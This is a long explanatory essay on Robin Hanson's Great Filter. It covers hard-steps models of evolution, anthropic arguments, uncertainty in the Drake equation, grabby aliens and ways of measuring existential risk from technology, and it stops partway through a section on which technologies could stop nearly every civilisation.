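# The Great Filter and the thresholds at which technology becomes more dangerous than beneficial

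## What is the Great Filter, and what does it have to do with technology?

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely improbable that lifeless matter gives rise to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. In *The Great Filter* (first written in 1996 and last revised in 1998), the economist Robin Hanson introduced the name and argued that such an obstacle must exist. He starts from the Great Silence, the absence of any observed sign of life or civilisation beyond Earth. The same puzzle is often called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was.

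Hanson was more interested in humanity's prospects than in aliens. Something stops nearly every planet from producing a civilisation that fills its galaxy, and humanity may have already passed this obstacle or may still face it. If much of the obstacle lies ahead, almost every civilisation may fail at some later stage of technological development.

### Why the silence needs explaining

Hanson expects at least some civilisations to spread beyond their home systems, which makes an empty sky surprising. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and a few individuals are enough to open a new one, even if the rest are content to stay put. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, Europeans explored instead. Hanson sees no reason for this pattern to stop at the edge of a solar system, as long as a society allows competition and lets its members act on minority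 views.

Spreading across the galaxy would not take long by astronomical standards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Where Are They?* (2008), considers self-replicating probes that land on a planet or asteroid, mine it, build copies of themselves and send the copies onwards. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. Such probes could reach every planet in it within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or within about twenty million years at a hundredth. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so any civilisations there have had ample time to spread this way.

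Hanson also argues that expansion on this scale would be visible. Colonists would put solar collectors around stars, changing the stars' light, or take stars apart for material. Yet Jupiter and the Sun are intact, and physical processes that don't involve life explain the appearance of nearby stars and galaxies very well.

Some scientists reject the puzzle because the search for extraterrestrial life has barely begun. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) report hearing this objection at an astronomers' symposium in *The Great Filter*, an article that shares its title with Hanson's essay. They answer that Hanson's chain ends in an explosion of colonies, which astronomers would have noticed by now. This answer works for civilisations that expand but does little to rule out quiet ones. The article also points out that the traces present-day Earth gives off would be hard to detect from another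 star. The Great Silence is therefore good evidence that no nearby civilisation has rebuilt the galaxy, but much weaker evidence that there are no civilisations nearby.

### Hanson's nine stages

Hanson lists his best guess at the steps from dead matter to a visible expansion. He does not claim the list is complete.

1. The right star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
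3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Where humanity is now
9. A colonisation explosion

Suppose that each stage has some probability of following once the stage before it has happened. The chance *P* that a single star system completes every stage is the product of these probabilities. If there are *N* star systems, the expected number of colonisation explosions is *N* × *P*. If that number were ten, and the systems were independent of one another, the chance of seeing no explosion would be about 1 in 22,000. Hanson concludes that the expected number cannot be much more than one.

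That makes *P* extremely small, because *N* is so large. Bostrom counts about 100 billion galaxies in the observable universe with about 100 billion stars in each, or 10²² stars. Hanson gives a billion trillion (10²¹) in his main text and roughly 10²² in his appendix, but the tenfold difference doesn't affect the argument. So the chance that any given star system produces a visible, expanding civilisation is at most around 1 in 10²², and the Great Filter is the name for the whole of that improbability.

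The conclusion does not depend on knowing which stage is hard, and it holds even if the list of stages contains mistakes. Hanson notes that if life can reach the last stage by a different route, the filter along humanity's route must be even larger, because all the routes together have produced nothing visible. Wilman and colleagues add that life elsewhere may mostly take forks that never lead towards technology, in which case the forks themselves are the filter. The reasoning applies only to the observable universe. As Bostrom observes, an infinite universe would almost certainly contain other civilisations, however improbable they were, but those beyond the observable part could never reach Earth or be seen from it.

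### Eleven steps of one in a hundred

Hanson shows that a chance of 1 in 10²² need not take a miracle. He counts eleven steps, which are not the same as the nine stages above. About nine are "hard steps", which evolution finds by trial and error and which would be expected to take longer than the time available. He estimates their number from the spacing of major changes in the fossil record. The remaining steps are getting the right sort of planet around the right sort of star, and a civilisation at humanity's stage not soon destroying itself.

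If each of the eleven steps cuts the numbers by an average factor of 100, the total is 100 multiplied by itself eleven times:

100¹¹ = 10²²

This matches the number of stars in view. For the planet, a factor of 100 means that one star in a hundred is suitable. Hanson estimates that a hard step took roughly 0.3 billion years on Earth, so a factor of 100 means an expected wait of about 30 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe. For the final step, it means a one per cent chance that a civilisation avoids both destroying itself and permanently banning colonisation. Wilman and colleagues remark that "filter" is almost the wrong word for the biological steps, because they can happen but take far longer than most planets have.

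Hanson chose the factor of 100 to make the product come out right, so the calculation shows what could be true but is not evidence that it is. The average is logarithmic, so the odds can vary widely between steps. For example, a step with odds of 1 in 10,000 and a step that always succeeds count the same as two steps with odds of 1 in 100. All eleven steps could be moderately hard, or one could account for nearly all of the filter. Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence, because people understand these steps least.

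A candidate for the Great Filter can seem severe and still be too weak on its own. If intelligent life arose only once in each galaxy, that would account for a factor of 10¹¹, but an equally large factor would be needed to explain why nobody has arrived from any of the other 100 billion galaxies.

### Why an easy past is bad news

An early filter consists of steps that humanity has already passed, and a late filter consists of steps still ahead. Together they must come to at least 10²², so the late steps must account for whatever the early steps don't. Hanson's essay became famous for concluding from this that the easier it was for life to reach the human stage, "the bleaker our future chances probably are".

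The trade-off is steep. The right-hand column below gives the highest chance of further success, calculated by simple division, that fits with expecting about one expanding civilisation among 10²² stars.

| Chance that a star system reaches humanity's stage | Civilisations that have reached that stage, within view | Chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10¹⁶ | at most about 1 in 10¹⁶ |
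| 1 in 10¹¹ (one per galaxy) | 10¹¹ | at most about 1 in 10¹¹ |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 100 | at most about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10²² | 1 | no limit |

Bostrom applied this to the search for life on Mars and hopes that the probes find nothing, a conclusion most people find perverse. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it would have to start easily, which would rule out one of the best candidates for an early filter. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than fossils of bacteria, because they would rule out more past stages as the filter. Hanson had said much the same about radio signals from another civilisation, which he considered valuable information but bad news for humanity's prospects.

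A hard past removes a reason for pessimism, but it does not guarantee survival. Bostrom states that even if humans are the only intelligent species ever to have evolved in the observable universe, their survival may still be in danger, since the emergence of intelligence and its later success could both be very improbable. In the table, "no limit" is consistent with a chance of 90 per cent or one in a billion. Estimating where the filter lies is a separate problem that depends on the timing of the hard steps and on how observers should reason about their own existence.

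### The link to technology

Hanson's list has only one transition left after the present, from a civilisation like humanity's to one that spreads between the stars. He thinks humanity's descendants have a real chance of making that transition within a million years. A civilisation would make it mainly by developing new technologies. So if there is a late filter, nearly every civilisation stops at some level of technology between humanity's present one and the one that interstellar colonisation requires.

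A filter on this stretch has to stop almost every civilisation. Bostrom rules out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes because some civilisations would escape them by luck and could go on to expand. He also rules out collapses like those of Rome or the Maya. A thousand-year recovery is negligible on a scale of billions of years, and a civilisation could fail a thousand times and still have reached Earth long ago. If destruction is the cause, that leaves existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of a civilisation's prospects. Bostrom suggests that the most likely source is a technological discovery that virtually every advanced civilisation eventually makes and that almost always leads to disaster. He presents this only as a possibility, and we cannot identify the technology from the Great Silence alone.

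A late filter could stop a civilisation from spreading to other stars without destroying it. Hanson considers the possibility that the space between the stars is much harsher than it looks, making fast travel impossible even for very advanced machines. Humanity would then have a good chance of surviving but little chance of ever leaving the solar system, even slowly. His final step also includes a permanent ban on colonisation, which a civilisation could impose on itself and survive under.

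Wilman and colleagues describe a gentler version, in which civilisations level off. If human energy use kept growing at 2.6 per cent a year, the waste heat alone would begin to warm the planet by about 2250. A civilisation that instead kept its population stable and its energy use per person constant might last a very long time without becoming conspicuous. When such proposals rest on choice, they face an objection Hanson raised against earlier writers, that the choice has to be the same almost everywhere and for ever, because a few dissenters are enough to start an expansion. A physical limit that binds everyone is a more plausible filter than a universal decision to stop growing.

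### Three kinds of threshold

People who worry that technology may become "too dangerous" at some point can mean at least three different things by it.

A **devastation threshold** is a level of technology at which civilisation is very likely to be devastated unless institutions change greatly. By analogy, if enough households in a town of closely packed timber houses start cooking on paraffin stoves, a fire will eventually burn down the whole town unless it sets up a fire brigade and enforces a building code. Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will bring humanity to such a threshold.

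A **net-harm threshold** is a level of technology past which further development is expected to do more harm than good. Fertiliser works similarly. The first sacks increase a field's harvest, but past a certain dose each additional sack scorches the crop and reduces the harvest. At that point the harvest is still better than it would be with no fertiliser. Likewise, passing a net-harm threshold makes further development a mistake without making the earlier development one.

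A **capability threshold** is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt when measurements show that a system has reached it. The legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood works the same way. Legislators choose a number, the police test drivers, and anyone over the limit has to stop driving. The limit is a workable point to step in, not the exact point at which driving becomes deadly, and legislators could have chosen it badly.

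A society can cross one of these thresholds without crossing another. It might cross a devastation threshold, reform its institutions in time, and then gain so much from later technology that it never reaches a net-harm threshold. Or it might cross a net-harm threshold through an accumulation of modest damage, with no risk of devastation. A capability threshold exists only if somebody sets one, and it protects people only if it is set below the point where the real danger begins.

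None of these thresholds depends on a late filter. If the filter is entirely early and humanity is alone in the observable universe, no other civilisation has ever faced advanced technology, so we can't infer from an empty sky how civilisations fare with it. A devastation threshold could still be twenty years away. Nor does a late filter imply such a threshold. If the late filter is just the impossibility of interstellar travel, nearly every civilisation stops there, and technology may never do more harm than good.

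The two lines of argument also concern risks of very different sizes. Wilman and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance that humanity will be destroyed within the next century at about one in six. That would be an appalling risk for people alive now, but it would be negligible as a filter because five in six civilisations would survive. It would reduce their number by a factor of 1.2, while explaining the Great Silence requires a factor of 10²². Even if a technology destroyed half of all the civilisations that discovered it, we couldn't detect the effect in the sky. Evidence about dangers of this size has to come from the technologies themselves and the institutions that handle them.

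### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and two ways of incurring it

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which presents an economic model of technology and survival, defines the **hazard rate** as the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened so far. The paper cites an estimate that the hazard rate from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the record of large natural disasters and how long other mammal species typically survive. Its model concerns the risk that humans add.

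**Cumulative risk** is the hazard rate added up over all future time. It is not itself a probability and can be larger than one. To turn it into a probability, raise the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of minus the cumulative risk:

probability of survival = *e*^(−cumulative risk)

A cumulative risk of 0.1 leaves about a 90 per cent chance of survival, and a cumulative risk of 2 leaves about 14 per cent. If the hazard rate stays fixed above zero forever, the cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of survival approaches zero. Long-term survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite.

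A civilisation can add to its total risk in two ways. **State risk** accumulates for as long as the civilisation stays at a given level of technology. Large nuclear arsenals are an example, because each additional year brings another chance of war. **Transition risk** comes from developing something new, regardless of how long people then keep it. A physics experiment that might destroy the world is dangerous when somebody runs it, and waiting ten years first does not by itself make it safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to Russian roulette, where the danger depends on how many times the player pulls the trigger, not on the time between pulls.

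The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, draws the same distinction for artificial intelligence, calling the second kind "step risk". In his model, an AI system in use has repeated opportunities to do harm, so state risk accumulates every month. Training a more capable system carries a step risk that does not depend on how fast the developer moves. Slowing down therefore adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, unless people use the extra time to learn how to make the systems safer.

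A hypothetical civilisation has a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year at its present level of technology. A new technology would reduce that rate to practically zero, but developing it carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the civilisation waits 200 years before developing it, the wait adds 200 × 0.002 = 0.4 to cumulative risk and the transition adds about 0.1, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of survival. If it waits only 100 years, the chance is 74 per cent. If it never develops the technology, it has a 14 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and that chance keeps falling afterwards. The example favours haste because it assumes that the new technology makes the civilisation safe and that nobody learns anything during the wait. The same arithmetic would favour delay if the new state were more dangerous than the old one, or if careful preparation could make the transition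 much safer.

The formula also converts a late filter made up of catastrophes into the same units. If only one civilisation in a hundred gets through, as in Hanson's eleven-step example, an average civilisation faces a cumulative risk of about 4.6 after humanity's stage. If the late filter were the entire Great Filter and let through only one in 10²², the cumulative risk would be about 51.

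## Does the silence of the universe mean that the filter lies ahead of us?

We can work out the size of the whole filter from the Great Silence, but not where it lies. The silence is a warning about our future only if the steps humanity has already passed were fairly easy. The history of life on Earth is the obvious evidence for this, but it is harder to interpret than it seems.

### Five locks in one hour

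Hanson uses combination locks to illustrate the difficulty. You have one hour to open five locks, in order, by trying numbers at random. The first lock has one ten-digit dial, the second has two, and so on up to five, so each lock takes on average ten times as long as the one before. All five locks open in time in about one in 10,000 attempts. The right-hand column gives the average time for each lock in those successful attempts.

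| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

The fifth lock is ten times harder than the fourth, but in the successful attempts both take about a quarter of an hour. A lock that usually takes 100 hours is about as likely to open in any one minute of the hour as in any other, so its difficulty affects how often attempts succeed but has almost no effect on when the lock opens in those that do. If the last lock were a thousand times harder, successes would be a thousand times rarer, but their times would be practically the same.

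The physicist Brandon Carter introduced this way of thinking about evolution in 1983. Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time *T* and life has to pass *n* hard steps. On the planets where life passes them all, each hard step takes about *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, and about the same time remains at the end. The chance of finishing in time is proportional to *T*ⁿ. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953. A human cancer typically needs six or seven rare mutations in one cell, and researchers have confirmed that its timing follows this power law. That doesn't show that evolution on Earth followed the same pattern.

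Carter thought that intelligent life usually takes much longer to evolve than a star's lifetime allows. He argued from the coincidence that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life, although the physics of stars has nothing to do with the pace of evolution. If intelligent life usually takes much less time than a star provides, humans should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it usually takes much longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do will mostly produce it late, as Carter concluded Earth did.

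*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) argues that if the evolution of intelligent life required several hard steps, the early start of life on Earth is no evidence that life starts easily. Even a hard first step would have had to happen early to leave time for the others.

The time Earth has left is more useful, but only for estimating the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. Carter first allowed for one or two, assuming that Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years. Later models cut this to roughly one billion years for complex life, and Carter raised his count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). These counts are rough. Hanson and colleagues take a habitable period of 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, and get about four hard steps. When they use the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear in place of the 1.1 billion, they get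 more than twelve. They use six as a middle estimate.

### Was the past hard enough?

A step with an expected time of 30 billion years and one with an expected time of 30 trillion years leave the same traces in the rocks, but the second contributes far more to the filter. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate the probabilities of different expected times for four transitions: the origin of life, the origin of complex cells (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction and human intelligence. For each transition, they began with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the expected times before considering the fossils. They gave equal weight to every order of magnitude, from the few minutes a fast bacterium needs to divide up to 10¹⁰ billion years. Then they updated on the fossil dates and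 corrected for the fact that nobody can observe a history in which the steps took too long.

The fossil dates are strong evidence against very fast steps but almost no evidence against very slow ones. One version of the analysis, which included all four transitions, gave a 0.03 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1 per cent chance of producing intelligent life. It gave an 89 per cent probability that the chance is below 1 in 10²⁴, which is too low to expect a second civilisation in the observable universe. The latter probability fell to 74 per cent with earlier dates for the origins of life and sexual reproduction.

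Some of this came from the prior, which gave a 29 per cent probability to chances below 1 in 10²⁴. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between long and extremely long expected times depends entirely on the prior, so they asked what prior would reverse the result. To give even odds that an Earth-like planet has a better than 1 per cent chance, the prior would have to rule out expected times above about 10 billion years for all four steps. This is a bold assumption because nobody knows how life began.

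*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025) challenges an earlier step in the reasoning. Carter had ruled out easy steps because he could not think of anything that would have delayed humans for billions of years. Mills and colleagues argue that humans came late because Earth became habitable for them late. They find several possible causes of delay in the history of Earth's surface, chiefly a lack of oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and Earth's atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after some 91 per cent of the planet's history. Complex cells and animals need far less, but even they probably had to wait for the first lasting rise in oxygen, roughly halfway through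 that history.

Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Plants and algae photosynthesise with structures that descend from captured bacteria, and biologists long treated that capture as a unique event. Yet an amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* captured a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago and has been turning it into the same kind of structure. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If those three had died out in the distant past, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed them. Other steps may look unique because the first success prevented a second. For example, once photosynthesis had filled the air with oxygen, life could no longer start the way it originally had.

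These are good reasons to doubt that a step was improbable just because it happened once, and late, but they don't show that the steps were probable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which the last two transitions could not happen until oxygen levels were high enough. Fast steps became more likely, but over 60 per cent of the probability stayed on rates that would give intelligent life a chance of less than 1 in 10¹². A late start removes Carter's evidence for slow steps but provides little evidence against them. Mills and colleagues say that they have a testable alternative and have not falsified the older model. They accept that the gaps between their five candidate steps, which average 0.84 billion years, are about as long as one would expect if the steps were hard.

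Their alternative could also leave the filter in the past but make it geological rather than biological. Intelligent life would still be rare if few rocky planets ever build up enough oxygen, or if most do so too late. Telescopes may be able to settle some of this. If there are no hard steps, biological or geological, older Earth-like planets should commonly have oxygen-rich atmospheres. If the origin of life is hard, signs of any life should be rare.

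Mills and colleagues think their argument also counts against the Great Filter, because they take the filter to depend on hard steps. This seems backwards to me, since Hanson inferred the filter's size from the empty sky and brought in hard steps afterwards to explain it. If evolution is easy and planets like Earth are common, the sky must look empty either because very few civilisations go on to expand or because they expand in ways that astronomers have not noticed.

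### What Mars could add

Mars offers a more direct test. Bostrom hopes that probes never find life there that arose independently of life on Earth, because such a discovery would suggest that the filter lies ahead of us.

In July 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a sample from a mudstone called Cheyava Falls, in an ancient river valley on Mars. The rock has pale spots with dark rims, and on Earth similar spots can form where microbes live. Scientists classify it as a potential biosignature, meaning that either life or chemistry without life may have produced the spots. The rover's instruments cannot determine which, according to Exame's *Nasa encontra possível pista de vida em Marte* (2026).

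A further study in 2026 found that the rock contains large, complex carbon structures of a kind that can form with or without life. Kyle Uckert of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who helped lead the study, said that it strengthens the evidence that ancient Mars could have supported life. Geo News' *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars* (2026) also quotes him as saying that it does not "push the needle any further towards biotic or abiotic origins". Universe Today's *Ancient Martian River Channel Yields Complex Organics* reports that NASA's other active rover, Curiosity, has identified more than 20 organic molecules in a crater some 3,800 kilometres away. These findings make it more plausible that Mars was once habitable, but they are not evidence that anything lived there.

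Scientists want to study the samples in laboratories on Earth. Exame reports that bringing them back could cost up to 11 billion dollars and might not happen until around 2040. NASA's budget proposal for 2026 pointed towards ending the programme.

For Bostrom's argument to apply, any past life found on Mars must have started independently of life on Earth. Hanson made this point about a Martian meteorite that researchers reported in 1996 to contain traces of single-celled life. If life began on one planet and travelled to the other, we would learn little about how easily it begins. Minerals and carbon in a rock more than three billion years old might convince scientists that microbes had lived there without showing whether those microbes were related to life on Earth.

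Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that a second, independent instance of a transition would rule out extremely long expected times for that transition, but later steps could still be as improbable as before. In their model, intelligent life stays rare even when life itself starts easily. Finding microbes on Mars with a separate origin would therefore eliminate one of the best candidates for an early filter but leave several others. A lifeless Mars would be only slightly reassuring, because we would expect to find one lifeless neighbour whether life starts on one planet in ten or one in a trillion.

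### An argument from our own existence

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of humanity, argues for a late filter without relying on fossil evidence. Her argument depends on the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that people who are unsure which of several possible worlds they live in should favour each world in proportion to the number of observers it contains.

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails and two people if it lands heads. You are one of the people created, and you know nothing else. Under the self-indication assumption, heads is twice as likely as tails. Many people reject this and think the two outcomes are still equally likely.

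Grace imagines three possible worlds, each with three planets and three stages of life. Humanity is at the middle stage, and the last is a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy. In every world, one planet reaches the last stage and the filter stops the other two. The worlds differ only in where the filter lies.

| Position of the filter | Planets that reach stages 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Planets that reach the middle stage |
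|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 3 |

The three worlds start out equally likely. You first take into account that you exist, which multiplies each world's probability by its total population and gives a ratio of 3:5:7. You then take into account that you are at the middle stage, which is true of one in three observers in the top row, one in five in the second row and three in seven in the bottom row. Multiplying by these fractions gives 1:1:3, so the probability of a late filter rises from one third to three fifths. With a realistic number of planets, the 3 would become enormous and a late filter would be close to certain.

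Many people like the self-indication assumption because it cancels the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity probably won't last much longer because we should not expect to be among its very earliest members. Grace argues that the same assumption leads back to a similarly pessimistic conclusion for a different reason.

Without the assumption, her argument gives no reason to favour a late filter. All three worlds contain at least one civilisation at the middle stage, so someone would find themselves at that stage whichever world was real, and the ratio stays at 1:1:1. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reason this way when they treat the existence of intelligent life on Earth as no evidence about how common it is. They found that under the self-indication assumption their own result would no longer hold, and evolution would appear to be fast and reliable.

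They reject it mainly because of what else it would commit them to. Anyone who accepts it must be practically certain, before making any astronomical observations, that the universe is vast or infinite, and must also take seriously any theory with enough people in it, such as one on which every planet has an astronomical number of copies on "other planes". I think this is a serious problem but not a refutation, because every rival principle also has awkward consequences.

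Even if we accept the assumption, "doom" may be the wrong word. The assumption favours worlds with many civilisations at humanity's stage. In some of those worlds, nearly all of these civilisations die. In others, they live for a very long time around their own stars because interstellar travel is impossible, or they spread in ways we cannot see. Grace's argument supports all of these possibilities and gives no reason to favour one over the others.

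### The trouble with multiplying best guesses

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the silence of the universe should not have surprised anyone. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins and the average time for which a civilisation stays detectable. They object that people usually put in one best guess for each factor, as if they knew its value exactly.

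"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example to show why multiplying best guesses is misleading. Suppose that the chance of a civilisation around any one star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we would then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if you repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range instead, the galaxy is empty in about 21 per cent of cases, because a few small factors are enough to make the product tiny. The average is still 100 civilisations because some draws give far more than that.

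Sandberg and colleagues replaced each best guess in the Drake equation with a range that reflects what scientists know. The range for the origin of life is by far the widest. Nobody knows how the first living thing arose, and if a specific combination of molecules had to form by chance, the expected wait could be extremely long. They centred the rate on an optimistic value of one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting mean number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32.

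"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates a 52 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that it is alone in the observable universe, before taking into account that we have seen no sign of other civilisations. Because these figures depend on the researchers' own judgement of the uncertainties, the paper also makes an estimate by combining values drawn at random from published estimates of each factor in the Drake equation. This lowers the chances of being alone to about 30 per cent for the galaxy and 10 per cent for the observable universe, which are still high enough that the silence is not a paradox.

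They then took the silence into account. The chance that we are alone rose to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy, and to between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. Failing to pick up radio signals from nearby stars hardly changes the figures. The high values come from assuming that civilisations could have settled the galaxy and that we would have noticed.

What the silence implies about the filter depends most on which factors we revise because of it. When an estimate turns out to be too high, we should mainly revise the factors we were least sure about. The silence cut the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the type of observation, but cut the median estimate for the lifetime of a civilisation by a factor of about two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence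 that humanity will soon go extinct.

This conclusion depends on ignorance and could change as scientists learn more. Sandberg and colleagues say that it fails if the uncertainty about the past steps shrinks to less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance that a civilisation becomes detectable is extremely uncertain. Their result depends heavily on uncertainty about the origin of life, and finding life on Mars that arose independently would remove most of that uncertainty. Mills and colleagues have added another plausible account of the past but have not yet narrowed the range of uncertainty.

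### Grabby aliens

Hanson has since proposed a different explanation for why we see no aliens. He and his colleagues divide aliens into quiet ones and loud, or "grabby", ones. Grabby civilisations expand quickly, last until others displace them, visibly change the space they control and prevent civilisations like ours from arising inside it.

They start from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared very early. The Sun will last about 10 billion years, but some stars last about two thousand times longer. The chance of passing every hard step grows as *T*ⁿ, where *T* is the time available and *n* is the number of hard steps. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is therefore a million times as likely to pass them all. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the far future, around small, long-lived stars. If planets around these stars can remain habitable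 for over a trillion years, and life needs two or more hard steps, humanity is among the earliest 1 per cent of civilisations.

Grabby aliens would explain why humanity appeared so early. If they will soon fill the universe, a civilisation like ours has to appear before they arrive or not at all. If they expand at close to the speed of light, the light from their frontier arrives only shortly before they do, so nearly every civilisation at humanity's stage would see an empty sky. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

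In this model, the silence does not require a barrier that almost no civilisation can pass. If the chance that a quiet civilisation turns into a grabby one is fairly high, quiet civilisations are rare and we should expect to have no neighbours. Assuming that quiet civilisations last a million years on average, the chance must be below about 1 in 10,000 before we should expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy, and below about 1 in 10 million before we should expect another to be active there now. Hanson and colleagues say that such low chances "would bode badly for humanity's future". An empty galaxy is therefore compatible with good prospects for us, while a radio signal from a quiet neighbour would be a bad sign.

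The model is speculative, and much of it depends on the puzzle it is meant to solve. If Mills and colleagues are right that there are no hard steps, humanity's early arrival is much less surprising. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept hard steps but explain our position differently, predicting that planets around small red stars are at least 10,000 times less hospitable to intelligent life than Earth. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life elsewhere must follow a path much like Earth's. Better knowledge of these planets could help decide between the two explanations.

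Another doubt is whether we would notice an expanding civilisation. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a preprint on machine civilisations, argues that expansion might leave only faint traces. If so, the fact that we see no expansion is weaker evidence that none is happening, and astronomers would do better to look for small artefacts than for rebuilt galaxies. It would also weaken the argument for a late filter, because the filter has to be enormous only if successful civilisations are easy to see.

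### How far the silence should move an estimate of danger

A calculation with two hypotheses shows how much these disagreements affect the estimated risk. The first hypothesis is that a lethal late filter destroys practically every civilisation at humanity's stage. The second is that the future is passable, meaning that catastrophe may happen but a fair share of civilisations survive and expand. Suppose, for illustration, that before considering the silence of the universe you give the lethal filter a probability of 5 per cent and put the chance of existential catastrophe in a passable future at one in six. Your overall estimate of that risk is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/6, or about 21 per cent.

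If the lethal filter exists, a silent sky is certain. If the future is passable, the sky will be silent with some probability *s*, which depends mainly on how likely it is that nobody else within view got as far as humanity. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the lethal filter is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × *s*)

| View of the universe | *s* | Lethal late filter | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
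| Nearly every civilisation at humanity's stage sees an empty sky, as with grabby aliens | about 1 | 5% | 21% |
| Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges for the Drake equation | 0.38 | 12% | 27% |
| Ranges drawn from published estimates | 0.10 | 34% | 45% |
| Near-certainty that civilisations are common | 0.000001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The middle rows use the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe as a stand-in for *s*. The bottom row is the classic frightening version of the argument, which requires more confidence about the origin of life than anyone can justify. I think the row with 0.38 is the most reasonable of the four, and in that row the silence raises the estimated probability of catastrophe by about six percentage points.

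Even that may be too high. A lethal late filter has to destroy nearly every civilisation, whatever its biology or politics, so a starting probability of 5 per cent is arguably generous. If you start at 1 per cent, the silence raises the probability to only about 2.6 per cent. The silence is also evidence for harmless late filters, such as the impossibility of interstellar travel, which would take some of the probability otherwise assigned to a lethal one.

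Accepting the self-indication assumption changes the answer more than any plausible adjustment to the other numbers. If a universe with a lethal filter contains a million civilisations at humanity's stage for every one in a passable and silent universe, the assumption multiplies the weight of the lethal filter by a million. Its probability then rises from 1 per cent, for example, to above 99.99 per cent.

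New evidence could also change the estimate. If scientists confirmed that life on Mars had started independently, and this lowered *s* from 0.38 to 0.10, a reader who began at 5 per cent would have to raise the probability of a lethal late filter from 12 to 34 per cent.

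## Which technologies could stop nearly every civilisation?

Many dangers could end human civilisation without helping to explain the Great Silence. A late filter has to stop almost every civilisation that reaches humanity's stage. It has to act before any of them spreads to other stars, because a single successful colony could start an expansion. The filter must also leave nothing behind that astronomers would have noticed.

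Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, point out that a late filter must work whatever a civilisation's starting conditions, biology or level of political coordination. For example, a danger that arises from rivalry between nations would not affect a species that had only one government.

### Why destroying 99 per cent is not enough

If one civilisation per galaxy reaches humanity's stage, there are 10¹¹ in the observable universe. The table shows how many of these would survive dangers of different severity. The last column gives the share of the whole filter of 10²² that each danger would explain, counted in factors of ten.

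| Civilisations destroyed | Survivors out of 10¹¹ | Share of the whole filter |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 50 billion | 1.4% |
| 99 in 100 | 1 billion | 9% |
| All but one in a billion | 100 | 41% |

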